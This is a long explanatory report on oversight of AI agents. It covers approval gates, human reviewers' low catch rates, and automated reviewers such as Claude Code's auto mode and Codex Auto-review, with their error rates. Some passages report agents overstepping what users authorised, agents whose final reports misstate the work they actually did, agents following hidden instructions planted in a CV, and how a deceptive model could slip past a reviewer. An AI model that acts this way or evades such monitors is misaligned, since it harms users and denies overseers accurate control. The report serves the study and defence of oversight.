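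Designers can make some actions easier to undo. In *The Perils of Agency* (2026), a study of how developers of agent products handle risk, one participant aimed to ensure that "whatever the agent does can be undone". An agent might move files to a recycling bin instead of deleting them, or save a draft instead of sending it. Podala Narasimha recommends pairing every tool that changes a system directly with one that only proposes the change.

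### Harm to people outside the decision

An action may harm someone other than the person who approves it. In *When Agents Act Unwatched*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) give the example of a booking agent that cancels another passenger's travel. They recommend checkpoints before actions that are hard to reverse, highly uncertain or likely to affect anyone besides the person who gave the agent the job.

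A company that counts only its own losses will choose gates that are too light. Suppose an agent wrongly reports a customer for not paying, and the error costs the company $50 and the customer $450. With *u* = 0 and the earlier numbers, confirming saves the company $0.25 per report, less than the extra $0.90 it costs. Including the customer's loss raises the saving to $2.50, which is more than the extra cost.

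The law can shift some of this loss back to the company. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) explains that agency law, which governs people who act on behalf of others, stops the person they act for from keeping the gains while refusing liability for the harm. Without that protection, outsiders would have little reason to deal with agents. But compensation comes after the harm, and only if the injured person finds out what happened and can prove it.

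A notify gate has another weakness here. The notice usually goes to the user, so the customer in the example doesn't see it and can't object. Shi and DiFranzo reviewed 63 public papers and documents about agents. Controls on tool use were clearly visible in 40, ways to recover from an error in only 2, and a way to challenge an action in only 1. Products may have protections that these documents don't mention. Still, a designer who relies on a notice should make sure that it reaches whoever the error would harm, or that the company checks on that person's behalf.

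### Small actions that add up

The formula covers one action at a time, but agents can repeat a mistake very quickly. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* compares a clerk who misreads a web page and places one bad order with an agent that places forty before anyone looks. With *u* = 0, the earlier numbers, and a $100 loss per bad order, confirming one order saves only $0.50. But if a single misreading would spoil all forty, confirming the first order makes sense, because a reviewer who catches the error there can prevent a $4,000 loss.

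The actions of separate agents can also add up to a large risk. In *The Irreversibility Budget*, Mohammadi and Bindschaedler (2026) simulated a company with 50 purchasing agents that could each place orders of up to $50,000. The company wanted no more than $250,000 at risk in total. A sudden price rise gave all the agents a reason to buy at once. Every order passed its own checks, but the company exceeded its limit in all 300 runs, by a factor of 2.4 on average. With 1,000 agents and the same limit, the factor was 48.

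Mohammadi and Bindschaedler propose a shared budget for losses that nobody could recover. Before each purchase, software outside the agents deducts a cautious estimate of that loss, and it blocks the purchase if the total would go over the limit. No run of the basic simulation exceeded the limit, but only 14% of the purchases prompted by the price rise went through, and some of the blocked ones may have been good. Losses could still exceed the limit if the software put a purchase in the wrong category or failed to allow for many purchases going wrong together.

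Stopping the agents once losses reached the limit worked less well. Losses ended at 1.03 times the limit when the software received loss data immediately, and at 2.2 times with a delay.

*RATION* (2026) sets a running limit on the changes an agent makes within a single task. It bases the limit on how many changes an agent normally made in past tasks, and intervenes when the count goes too high. Limits like this can be combined with the gate on each action, so that a $40 refund needs only a notice but the hundredth refund of the day must wait for a person.

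### When to ask

Even a good question wastes a person's time if the agent asks it at the wrong moment. Decision theorists judge whether to ask by the value of information, meaning whether the answer is likely to improve the result enough to justify the interruption. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, built agents that make this judgment before asking a user to clarify a request. In four kinds of task, including flight booking and medical diagnosis, the method matched or beat the best hand-tuned rules for when to ask. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) limits how many questions an agent may ask and also takes into account how demanding and how justified each one is. Both papers study questions in general, so neither shows how often people would catch a dangerous action.

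In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) studied when to pause during a long task. They first watched eight people supervise agents. The participants commonly looked at the result and, if it was wrong, went back through the steps to find the first error, told the agent how to fix it, and waited while it redid the work.

The researchers turned this pattern into a scheduling problem. Their model gives each step a chance of success and assumes that one error spoils every later step. For any two possible checkpoints, it calculates the expected time for checking, finding an error and redoing the work. It then works backwards from the end of the task to find the set of checkpoints with the lowest total time. In one five-step example, the early steps were the least reliable. Once the user had verified step 1, the best plan was to check again after steps 2, 3 and 5.

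In a test of the model, 48 people supervised a simulated agent as it shopped, edited images and played a cooking game. Compared with a single check at the end, checks placed by the model cut the average task time by 13.5%, from 265 to 229 seconds, and 39 of the 48 people preferred them. They saved about 29% of the time when the error came early and about 2% when it came in the middle, but made the task 4.5% slower when it came late.

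Every pair of trials in this comparison contained a planted error, so the benefit would be smaller for an agent that usually gets the task right. In the study's simulations, the model did only slightly better than random checks at the best frequency, so most of the gain seems to come from checking about the right number of times.

The model also counts only time. For a 16-step task with 99% reliability at each step, its recommended schedule is a single check at the end, which would be too late to stop a mistaken payment at step 9. Zhou and colleagues suggest that future versions could include financial and other harms, with mandatory checks before high-stakes actions.

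OpenAI advises that an agent do as much safe work as it can, then pause immediately before the risky step. For the cancelled flight, confirming the traveller's dates early could prevent a wasted search, but the assistant would still need approval for the exact flight and fare just before paying.

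## Do people catch bad actions when asked to approve them?

In a 2026 experiment with more than a thousand people, reviewers caught about one in seven dangerous actions. The cost model above is based on the assumption that a reviewer catches half of an agent's errors.

### An experiment with 1,053 testers

The figures come from Anthropic's August 2026 article *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, in which the company announced that an automated reviewer would replace approval prompts by default on most plans. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving it did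 no harm.

The testers refused the dangerous command in 143 cases (13.6%). The automated reviewer, a model that judges each command before it runs, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%), including 800 that testers had approved. Testers refused only 6 that it allowed, so using both would have stopped 943 commands and missed 110.

Testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The automated reviewer's catch rate stayed flat.

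The testers weren't protecting their own code, so they may have paid less attention than a developer at work. But they knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the results provide little evidence of how much individual reviewers differ. The decline over a session may also be partly because the people who reached 50 prompts were the ones who clicked fastest.

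Anthropic was also testing its own product, and the article doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers or the automated reviewer refused. This matters because a reviewer could catch every dangerous command by refusing everything. In a blog post also titled *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) agrees that constantly clicking to approve actions won't keep anyone safe, but points out that the automated reviewer still let 11% of the dangerous commands through.

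If reviewers caught only 13.6% of bad payments, confirmation would no longer be worth its cost in the model. With the earlier numbers and no way to recover the money, it would avoid $0.68 in losses per payment but cost an extra $0.90. A notice would be cheaper, but it wouldn't recover the money. When losses can't be undone, a spending limit or a block may be a better response to poor review than another prompt.

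Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety software had flagged. A model graded how much harm each session did and how clearly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated reviewer. These users weren't randomly assigned to a mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

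### Approval fatigue and automation bias

Approval fatigue is the decline in a person's attention as they answer more approval requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives it as a reason for building the automated reviewer. Automation bias is the tendency to trust an automated system's output too much and check it too little, and it can affect even the first request.

Both problems are older than language models. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) begins its history with Lisanne Bainbridge, who argued in 1983 that automating routine work turns people into supervisors while taking away the practice they need to step in. Later researchers found that people monitor reliable machines less closely. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) cites similar findings from computer security. Few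 people read or understood the permissions an app requested when they installed it, and many accepted consent boxes that looked like familiar boilerplate. A 2013 study of browser security warnings found that their effect depended strongly on their design.

Fatigue can't explain most of the failures in Anthropic's experiment, because testers missed about 83% of dangerous commands even early in a session. They may have trusted the agent from the start, or carried over a habit of clicking "approve" from other software.

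Many users stop reviewing altogether. Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users have either turned on a mode that skips permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that 25% of interactive sessions start with the checks off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble with agents and files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the approval prompt gave the user too little information. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code is in that file.

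*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than preference. Software that turns a run of approvals into a standing permission could therefore be relying on approvals people gave without thinking, and a track record built from those approvals would have the same flaw.

Reviewers may also become less thorough over months. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed coding agents' pull requests on open-source projects. Their approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. The number of comments on specific lines of code fell by 22% from the first tenth of their reviews to the last. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the same months, so the reviewers hadn't simply become more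 lenient overall. But the agents' code may have improved, which would justify approving more and commenting less, and Yu and colleagues had no direct measure of its quality.

### What independent experiments found

People sometimes catch bad actions much more often than Anthropic's testers did. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked people from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated assistant through a day of e-mail, travel and spending. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 people who were asked to approve or refuse every action refused about 60% of this overreach. Their answers varied widely by action. While 88% let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, only 21% let it post publicly that the user was travelling.

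These participants had an easier job because the study took only about 11 minutes, every prompt described the action in plain language, and more than a third of the actions were out of bounds. Some approvals may not have been mistakes, since a person could reasonably want the $12 travel insurance the assistant proposed to add.

Errors are harder to catch when they look like finished work. Dissanayake and colleagues gave 36 people Python tasks and a coding agent that sometimes made a mistake the supplied tests didn't detect. People fixed 28 of 71 such mistakes (39%). They went beyond the required tests in 65 of the 71 cases, but in 23 of those they only did generic checks, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own code. In one task, the agent ignored refunds when it added up a bill. A test with one charge and an equal refund would have exposed the error, because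 the total should have been zero. People rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of the cases where they failed to fix the mistake.

Very few people notice when an attacker has compromised the agent they are using. In *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), 303 people worked with agents that the researchers had secretly compromised. One, a recruitment assistant, ranked candidates according to an instruction hidden in a CV. People who saw only a general warning at the start noticed something wrong 8.6% of the time. The study measured whether people noticed the deception, not whether they approved an action, so its figures aren't directly comparable with the others.

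Technical skill seems to help people catch some errors but not others. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, advanced programmers fixed 57% of the hidden mistakes and beginners fixed 17%, though there were only seven advanced programmers and six beginners. In Li and colleagues' study, people with technical expertise noticed slightly fewer deceptions than other participants. The researchers suggest that the experts focused on the quality of the agent's work and assumed the agent itself was sound.

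Supervision can still be useful. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people who watched an agent operate a screen helped it avoid manipulative web pages, mainly because they often stopped the task when the agent did something unexpected. But watching was tiring, and some people missed actions while switching between the agent's written plan and the live screen.

### Approving one step or a whole plan

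Anthropic found that in real use, people reject 3% of single permission requests but 39% of plans. This may be because users are well placed to judge whether a plan describes the work they want done. Approving a single command takes technical judgment, often while the user is busy with something else. Plans and previews of file edits also give users more information than the usual one-line command, according to Wang and colleagues.

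However, a rejection rate doesn't measure how many bad actions people catch. If one command in a thousand were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of commands, so a 97% approval rate doesn't prove users are careless. A user may also reject a safe plan because they prefer another approach. The 39% suggests people engage with plans, but not that they would spot a bad one.

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested whether people catch an AI agent's flawed plans, using 248 participants and six everyday tasks, including booking flights and making credit card payments. The agent's plans were flawed for three tasks and sound for the other three. Most people trusted the flawed plans, and only 3% to 27% withheld their trust, depending on the task and the group.

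About half of the participants could edit the plans. Their edits improved one plan on average and made four worse. The plan they improved had put two actions into one step, so the agent missed a transaction. Between 10% and 13% of the participants who could edit that plan got a correct result, and none of the others did. In a task that started with a perfect plan, editing cut the success rate from 95% to 75% when the agent carried out the plan unsupervised.

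A sound plan can also go wrong when the agent carries it out. In another of He and colleagues' tasks, the plan was correct but the agent often picked the wrong travel itinerary. Only 6% of results were right when people took no part in planning or execution, and 23% when they could step in during execution. As *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out, someone who approves a high-level plan can't catch an error in the details of a later action. For example, a traveller who approves "book a seat on the 2:30 flight" hasn't checked the date the assistant will enter.

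Agents also depart from their plans. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) examines 2,646 coding sessions, in which agents dropped an average of 27.7% of their planned steps. Developers were no more likely to change an agent's code when it had departed further from its plan, so many departures were probably harmless. But the further an agent departed from its plan, the more its final report tended to resemble the plan instead of the actual work. A user who approves the plan and later reads only the report could easily miss the difference. Plan approval is therefore useful alongside the gates on risky actions, but it is a poor replacement for them.

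### Fewer prompts

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats human attention as limited. It compares a system that asks a person to approve five actions a day with one that asks for five hundred approvals, and argues that the person is much more likely to approve a malicious action in the second. The paper's results come from modelling, not from tests with people. The drop from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's experiment fits the argument, but the 17% also suggests that showing people fewer prompts of the same kind wouldn't be enough.

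Yan's study tested two ways of reducing prompts. In one, an automated reviewer let 8 harmless actions through and passed the other 10, including all 7 cases of overreach, to the participant. These participants approved 46% of the overreach, compared with 40% for participants who answered all 18 requests. Answering fewer routine requests didn't make people stricter, but the session was so short that few would have grown tired anyway.

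Another group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. This cut the average number of prompts from 18.0 to 10.9. But participants chose "ask" for 81% of their rules, and when the assistant asked, they approved two-thirds of the overreach. This group stopped about 40% of the overreach, compared with about 60% for people who answered every request. Yan recruited some extra participants for this group alone, so the comparison isn't fully randomised. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that people who write their own rules will be better protected.

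Some users seem to watch the agent instead of approving each action. According to usage data cited in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), experienced Claude Code users turn on automatic approval more often than newer users, but also interrupt the agent more often. This could be a sensible use of attention when the work can be undone, but it wouldn't stop a bad payment that goes through in less than a second.

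### Clearer displays

Hossain and colleagues tested whether better information helps people catch bad actions. In their example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies the raw invoice rows into a file, then asks to send the file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks ordinary, so a short approval prompt gives no sign that anything is wrong.

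The researchers divided 80 volunteers among four displays. Each volunteer judged 12 requests, half of which broke the user's instructions.

| What the display showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
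| The user's instructions and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. Organising those facts around the consequence may have helped further, but with only 20 people per display, that extra gain could be due to chance. The best display took twice as long to use as the short prompt, and people using it still approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests. A display like this makes more sense for a few important actions than for hundreds of routine ones.

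A clearer display can also make people more confident without making them more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people using an agent that browses the web. The new display helped people find errors faster but didn't meaningfully improve their final judgements. When people missed an error, they were more confident than before that the agent was right. Across the studies, people often accepted a wrong answer because the steps that led to it looked reasonable.

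Interrupting people may work better than informing them. In Li and colleagues' study, people noticed 8.6% of the deceptions with the warning at the start, 20.0% when a reminder accompanied every answer, and 25.0% when an alert stopped their work. The paper gives inconsistent sizes for the three groups, so the differences are hard to judge. The alert also appeared only when the agent's output was suspicious, so it relies on software that can already recognise the problem.

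### Planted errors

A company can test how well its reviewers catch errors by planting some for them to find. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes this for companies that use AI agents in their own research. They would count how many planted flaws got past both the AI monitors and the human reviewers, and measure the time from an agent's action to a person's fix. According to the paper, nobody has yet run such a test on the human reviewers or shared the results. The method in Anthropic's experiment would suit approval prompts, because a company could test its reviewers by changing only the text, without running anything dangerous.

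A few planted errors give only a rough estimate of a reviewer's catch rate. If a reviewer catches 10 out of 20, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 27% to 73%. A company would learn more by combining results from many reviewers than by ranking individuals.

Planted errors might also make reviewers more careful, if they learn afterwards what they missed. Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants their results halfway through the study. People fixed 28% of the hidden mistakes before this feedback and 51% after it, though practice may account for some of the improvement. One participant said failing a task had made them suspect a trap, so they checked more thoroughly.

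The extra care people take after seeing an obvious failure may not last. They fixed a hidden mistake in 12 of 24 cases when it came straight after a task with an obvious failure, but in only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Only six people contributed to the second figure, so the evidence is weak. But if attention fades this quickly, occasional planted errors would measure how well people review but do little to improve it.

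## Can software take over routine approvals?

Some coding agents already work this way. Claude Code has an automated reviewer that runs in auto mode. According to Anthropic's documentation, interactive sessions in recent versions start in this mode on every plan. A request usually reaches the user only if a fixed rule requires it or the reviewer keeps blocking the agent.

Code review is also becoming more automated. InfoQ's *Meta Brings Code Review Auto-Approval More Mainstream with PyTorch GreenLight* (2026) reports that PyTorch, an open-source machine-learning project, lets an AI reviewer approve pull requests from its own maintainers. The approach comes from Meta, whose RADAR system accepts low-risk changes after safety checks, a risk score and a review by a language model.

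### Three tiers of action

Auto mode doesn't review everything. Anthropic sorts the agent's actions into three tiers:

- Tools that can't change anything, such as reading and searching files, run without review. So do specific commands the user has already allowed. Auto mode suspends any permission broad enough to run arbitrary code, because otherwise the most dangerous commands would skip the reviewer.
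- The agent can also write and edit files inside the project folder without review. The reasoning is that developers can inspect these edits later and reverse them with version control, which keeps earlier versions of each file.
- Everything else goes to the automated reviewer, including shell commands, web requests, changes outside the project and handing work to another agent.

The second tier resembles a notify gate, except that nobody sends a notice. The third tier is a confirm gate where a model approves or rejects the action.

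### How the reviewer decides

The reviewer model works in two stages. It first gives a one-word verdict, with instructions to block the action if in doubt. If it allows the action, the action runs. Otherwise, it looks at the same material again and reasons through the case before deciding.

In Anthropic's tests, the quick first stage alone would have blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions, and the second stage reduced this to 0.4%. But the second stage can only release actions that the first one stopped, and some of those it released were dangerous, so the share of dangerous actions let through (the false-negative rate) rose from 6.6% to 17%.

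The reviewer compares the action with more than twenty rules about things like destroying data, weakening security and skipping review of shared systems. It then checks for exceptions and evidence that the user asked for the action. A general request isn't enough. According to Anthropic's configuration guide, "clean up the repo" doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite a project's shared history, but a direct request to overwrite it does.

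The reviewer reads only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The software removes the agent's explanations because they might persuade the reviewer that a bad action was safe or that the user had agreed to it. It also removes tool results, since a web page or file can contain hostile instructions. A separate program scans those results and warns the agent about suspicious text.

Anthropic tested the reviewer with other combinations of inputs. Adding the agent's messages and the tool results made it worse at catching actions that went too far. Leaving out both of those and the user's messages gave the lowest miss rate, but the reviewer then blocked actions users had plainly asked for.

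Withholding tool results can deprive the reviewer of information needed to judge an action. Suppose a user asks the agent to cancel an old computing job, and the agent looks up the list of jobs and cancels job 317. The reviewer sees the number 317 but not the list, so the reviewer can't check whether the job belongs to someone else.

### What happens after a block

A blocked request goes back to the agent, not to a person, with the reason and an instruction to find a safer route rather than work around the block. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. If nobody is there to ask, as in a scheduled job, it ends the run. Claude Code also refuses an action if the reviewer fails to return a verdict.

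A rough calculation shows why the agent gets the first chance to respond. Suppose 10 out of 10,000 actions are dangerous. With a 17% miss rate and a 0.4% rate of false blocks, the reviewer would stop about 8 of the dangerous actions and 40 harmless ones. About five out of six blocks would be false alarms, and if they all went to a person, that person might soon start clicking "approve" again.

The limit on repeated blocks stops the agent from trying variations until one gets through. False blocks can cluster, because a reviewer that doesn't recognise a company's own server may block every attempt to use it. If false blocks were independent, three in a row would be extremely rare. Anthropic says repeated blocks for one destination usually mean the reviewer lacks context, and recommends adding the destination to a list of trusted systems.

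Sending code or secrets to an outside destination is the one category of action that the reviewer should never approve by default. Anthropic explains that a user who wants to do this has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. The rule is meant to block these actions, but it still depends on the model to detect them.

### Anthropic's error rates

The March 2026 figures come from two sets of real actions. Anthropic measured the 0.4% false-block rate on 10,000 tool calls by its own employees, and the 17% miss rate on 52 actions in which an agent had tried to help but gone beyond what the user authorised.

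The sample has only 52 actions, and about nine misses give a 95% confidence interval of roughly 9% to 30% for the miss rate. It also includes only actions that an employee refused or someone flagged later, so it leaves out any that nobody noticed. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but accepted weak evidence of consent, such as the user's approval of a similar action earlier.

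For the August figures, Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, added synthetic attacks to recorded coding sessions. Anthropic used the successful ones to improve the reviewer, mainly by giving it more information about the systems it was protecting. Across these attacks and a second set that Anthropic never had access to, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. On the second set, the improved reviewer caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. This is good evidence that the changes helped with unfamiliar attacks. The 7% rate can't be compared directly with the 17% rate, because the two tests used different kinds of actions.

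The earlier comparison of flagged sessions is weaker evidence. It found serious unrequested harm in 2.4% of flagged sessions in auto mode and 6.3% of those with manual approval, but some users choose manual approval because the work is dangerous. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a collection of customer stories published by Anthropic, includes an account from an engineer at the software company Gusto who describes leaving auto mode to check each action on production systems by hand. If many users do this, manual sessions will have more opportunities for serious harm.

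The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. Suppose manual mode and auto mode each had 10,000 sessions, and 10 sessions in each mode caused serious harm. If the software flagged all the seriously harmful sessions, plus 150 other manual sessions and 410 other auto-mode sessions, the shares would be 6.3% for manual mode and 2.4% for auto mode, even though the two modes were equally safe. Anthropic doesn't report how often it flagged sessions in each mode.

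### Auto-review in Codex

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a similar reviewer but a different rule for what gets reviewed. Codex runs commands in a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits which files they can change and whether they can use the network. OpenAI's *Auto-review* explains that the reviewer considers only requests that need approval, most of which are requests to go beyond those limits. Anything the sandbox already allows runs without review.

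| | Claude Code's auto mode | Codex's Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| What runs without review | Safe tools, specific allowed commands and edits inside the project | Anything already allowed inside the sandbox |
| What the reviewer reads | The user's messages and the agent's tool calls | Those, plus tool results and the messages the agent showed the user |
| When repeated blocks stop the agent | Three in a row, or twenty in a session | Three in a row, or ten in the last fifty reviews |
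| What happens then | The user approves actions by hand | Codex ends its current turn |

A Codex user can override a block, but only for one retry of that exact action. The reviewer also checks the retry and can still refuse it.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the effect with 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. The sandbox allowed 9,280 of them. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and blocked 7. The agent found another way to continue after 4 of those blocks and stopped to ask the user after the other 3. With manual approval, the user would have received all 720 requests.

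Much of this reduction depends on the sandbox, which keeps 93% of the actions away from the reviewer. The reviewer caught 90.3% of synthetic cases of agents going too far. Its miss rate was therefore 9.7%, compared with 17% for Anthropic's reviewer, but Anthropic tested real cases, so the figures don't show which reviewer is better.

Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to compare how well the products resist hidden instructions. None of 720 attempts succeeded against the Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. But only 0.09% succeeded against the Claude models with no permission checks, so most of their resistance came from the models themselves. Auto-review may have made more difference in Codex, where 19.03% of attacks succeeded with full access. OpenAI has since released a new version of Auto-review.

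### When permission is unclear

Automated reviewers do much worse when a request doesn't state its limits. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Code's auto mode on 128 requests to cancel jobs, restart services, and delete old files or branches (separate lines of work on a project's code). They deliberately made many of the requests vague. An answer key listed what the agent was allowed to change for each request, and the permitted and forbidden targets had similar names.

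The agent attempted 142 changes outside its permission, and 115 of them (81%) went through. Of these, 51 were edits to files inside the project, so the reviewer never saw them. In many cases the agent couldn't find the usual command for deleting something, so it edited the file that recorded what existed. Version control is less of a safeguard when a file controls a running system, because the change may take effect before anyone inspects it.

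The reviewer also approved 64 of the 91 forbidden changes it did see (70%) and blocked 32% of the permitted ones it saw. Ji and colleagues point out that this doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17%, because their test focuses on actions near the boundary between permitted and forbidden, which are less common in everyday work. They ran each request only once, with one model, in April 2026.

*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used the same requests to test newer versions of three products. The reviewer in Claude Code approved 54% of out-of-scope actions, compared with 80% for Qwen Code, Alibaba's coding agent, and 93% for Codex. Each reviewer judged only its own agent's actions, so these rates aren't a fair ranking.

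The reviewers often lacked the information they needed. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke a rule that appeared in neither the user's request nor the tool results. For example, under the answer key, the agent could delete only the user's own files, but the request didn't say so. A stranger would have had to guess too. Asking the user has an advantage here because they know what they meant, provided that they read the question.

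Yang and colleagues then added the missing limits to the requests and had the reviewers judge the same actions again:

| Reviewer | Out-of-scope actions approved, limits unstated | Out-of-scope actions approved, limits stated |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% |
| Codex | 92% | 20% to 26% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% |

The reviewers also blocked fewer permitted actions. The agents improved even more. When the agents repeated the tasks with the limits stated, they proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 runs. However, the limits came from the answer key and were complete, while real users rarely give complete instructions.

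Stronger models didn't reliably help in tests by Yang and colleagues, although Trębacz and colleagues had found more powerful models better at judging both risk and the user's intentions. Codex and Qwen Code did not improve with a stronger model. In Claude Code, the stronger model cut misses from 10 out of 24 to 1, but only because it refused to answer any of the second-stage questions, and the software treats a refusal as a block. Many more legitimate actions were also blocked.

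Tool results did help the reviewers once the limits were clear. In a separate test that used the same procedure for several models, the reviewers missed 60% of out-of-scope job cancellations when they couldn't read tool results and 4% when they could. Auto mode loses this benefit because it withholds tool results. Yang and colleagues didn't test tool results that contained hostile text, so they can't say whether showing them to the reviewer would be worth the risk.

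Whether an automated reviewer is worth using can depend on how clear the permissions are. In the earlier payment example, errors cost an average of $5 per payment without review, and a confirm gate with a person who catches half of them brings the average cost to $3.50. Suppose an automated review costs $0.05 and each block takes $1 of a person's time to resolve correctly. The average cost is then about $0.91 with Anthropic's March error rates, but about $3.88 with the rates Ji and colleagues found for actions the reviewer saw, which makes the person cheaper. These error rates come from coding and may not apply to payments, so a company would need to measure its own.

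### The case against a probabilistic reviewer

A fixed rule gives the same answer every time, but a model may not. Yang and colleagues had Claude Code's reviewer judge the same 24 out-of-scope actions three times, and it approved 13, 10 and 16 of them. An accountant can check a $500 refund limit by reading it and testing a few amounts, but nobody can establish what a model will approve in the same way.

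Willison wants more independent confirmation that auto mode resists hidden instructions, and would rather find practical ways to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm. Restricting access is a stronger protection where possible, because it doesn't depend on anyone recognising a bad action. But an agent that pays suppliers needs access to money, so someone or something still has to judge its payments.

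A lower miss rate can also encourage people to let agents do more. In Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers, people let through nearly eight times as many dangerous commands as auto mode did. If agents in auto mode attempted eight times as many dangerous commands, about the same number would get through. Vorwerck reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the old default. Longer unattended work creates more chances for dangerous attempts, though not necessarily nine times as many attempts.

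Trębacz and colleagues say they don't expect this kind of automated reviewer to provide "deterministic guarantees" of safety, and their own testers found ways to mislead it. They also warn that it isn't a defence against a model that deliberately hides its intentions, since such a model could make a harmful request look harmless or act inside the sandbox, where its actions aren't reviewed.

They argue that the realistic alternative is often worse. Frustrated users turn the checks off or write very broad permissions. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizeable minority of OpenAI's own users allowed every command beginning with "python". Anthropic says auto mode is a substantial improvement for people who skip permission checks, but "arguably a regression" for people who carefully review every action. That is a fair description, though the tester experiment suggests that few people review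 so carefully.

Both companies also put fixed limits around the reviewer. OpenAI requires its staff to run Codex in a sandbox, with a network policy that allows expected destinations, blocks unwanted ones and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. In Claude Code, any blocks an organisation has set apply before the reviewer considers an action.

Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, even though human reviewers missed most of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's own experiment. The advice makes sense only if these reviews are rare enough for people to take their time and the approval prompt gives them enough information. An automated check before the person decides would also help.

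Some customers apply the same caution to messages. In Vorwerck's account, an engineer at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, checks the agent's comments on colleagues' code before they go out. A manager at Garner Health configured auto mode not to approve e-mails or chat messages to other people. These customers chose to appear in Anthropic's marketing, so their experience doesn't show how well the approach works elsewhere.

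A Claude Code user can keep a person in charge of a particular action by writing an "ask" rule, which always prompts before the action runs. But Anthropic warns that a rule for commands beginning with "git push", which uploads code, won't catch an upload written in another form. A more reliable check has to inspect the whole command.

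## Why should an agent's record decide how closely it is watched?

People and automated reviewers both let bad actions through, so the damage an agent does depends largely on how many bad actions it attempts. Its track record is evidence of how often it attempts them. A track record is a count of how a reviewer judged an agent's past actions of one kind. For the accounts agent, it might show 2,000 proposed payments, 12 of which a reviewer found wrong.

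*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a report with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, supports using an agent's record to set its level of oversight. Its companion report on agents advises developers to use performance data to decide when to relax approval requirements, so that greater autonomy is "earned rather than granted by default". The companion report also says that governance frameworks and regulation have yet to catch up with this idea.

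### The case for earned autonomy

People have limited time to review an agent's work, and its record shows where review is likely to catch the most errors. Suppose the accounts agent gets 0.1% of refunds wrong and 2% of payments to new suppliers. A reviewer can expect about one error in 1,000 refunds and about 20 in 1,000 supplier payments. If the reviewer has time for only one of the two, the supplier payments are the better choice unless a wrong refund costs at least 20 times as much as a wrong supplier payment.

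Too much checking can also stop work from getting done. *Trust Between AI Agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which checking a teammate's work had a cost. Some AI agents checked less once the teammate had built up a reliable record. Those that kept checking everything hesitated longer and were more likely to fail through indecision than through misplaced trust. The best amount of checking depended on the environment, though, and people supervising agents may behave differently.

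A record can also be more precise than an impression. In the earlier payment example, a notice becomes cheaper than a confirmation once the agent is wrong less than 0.36% of the time. An agent that gets one payment in 100 wrong should therefore have to ask for confirmation, while one that gets one in 300 wrong should only have to send a notice. Nobody can reliably distinguish those two error rates through casual use.

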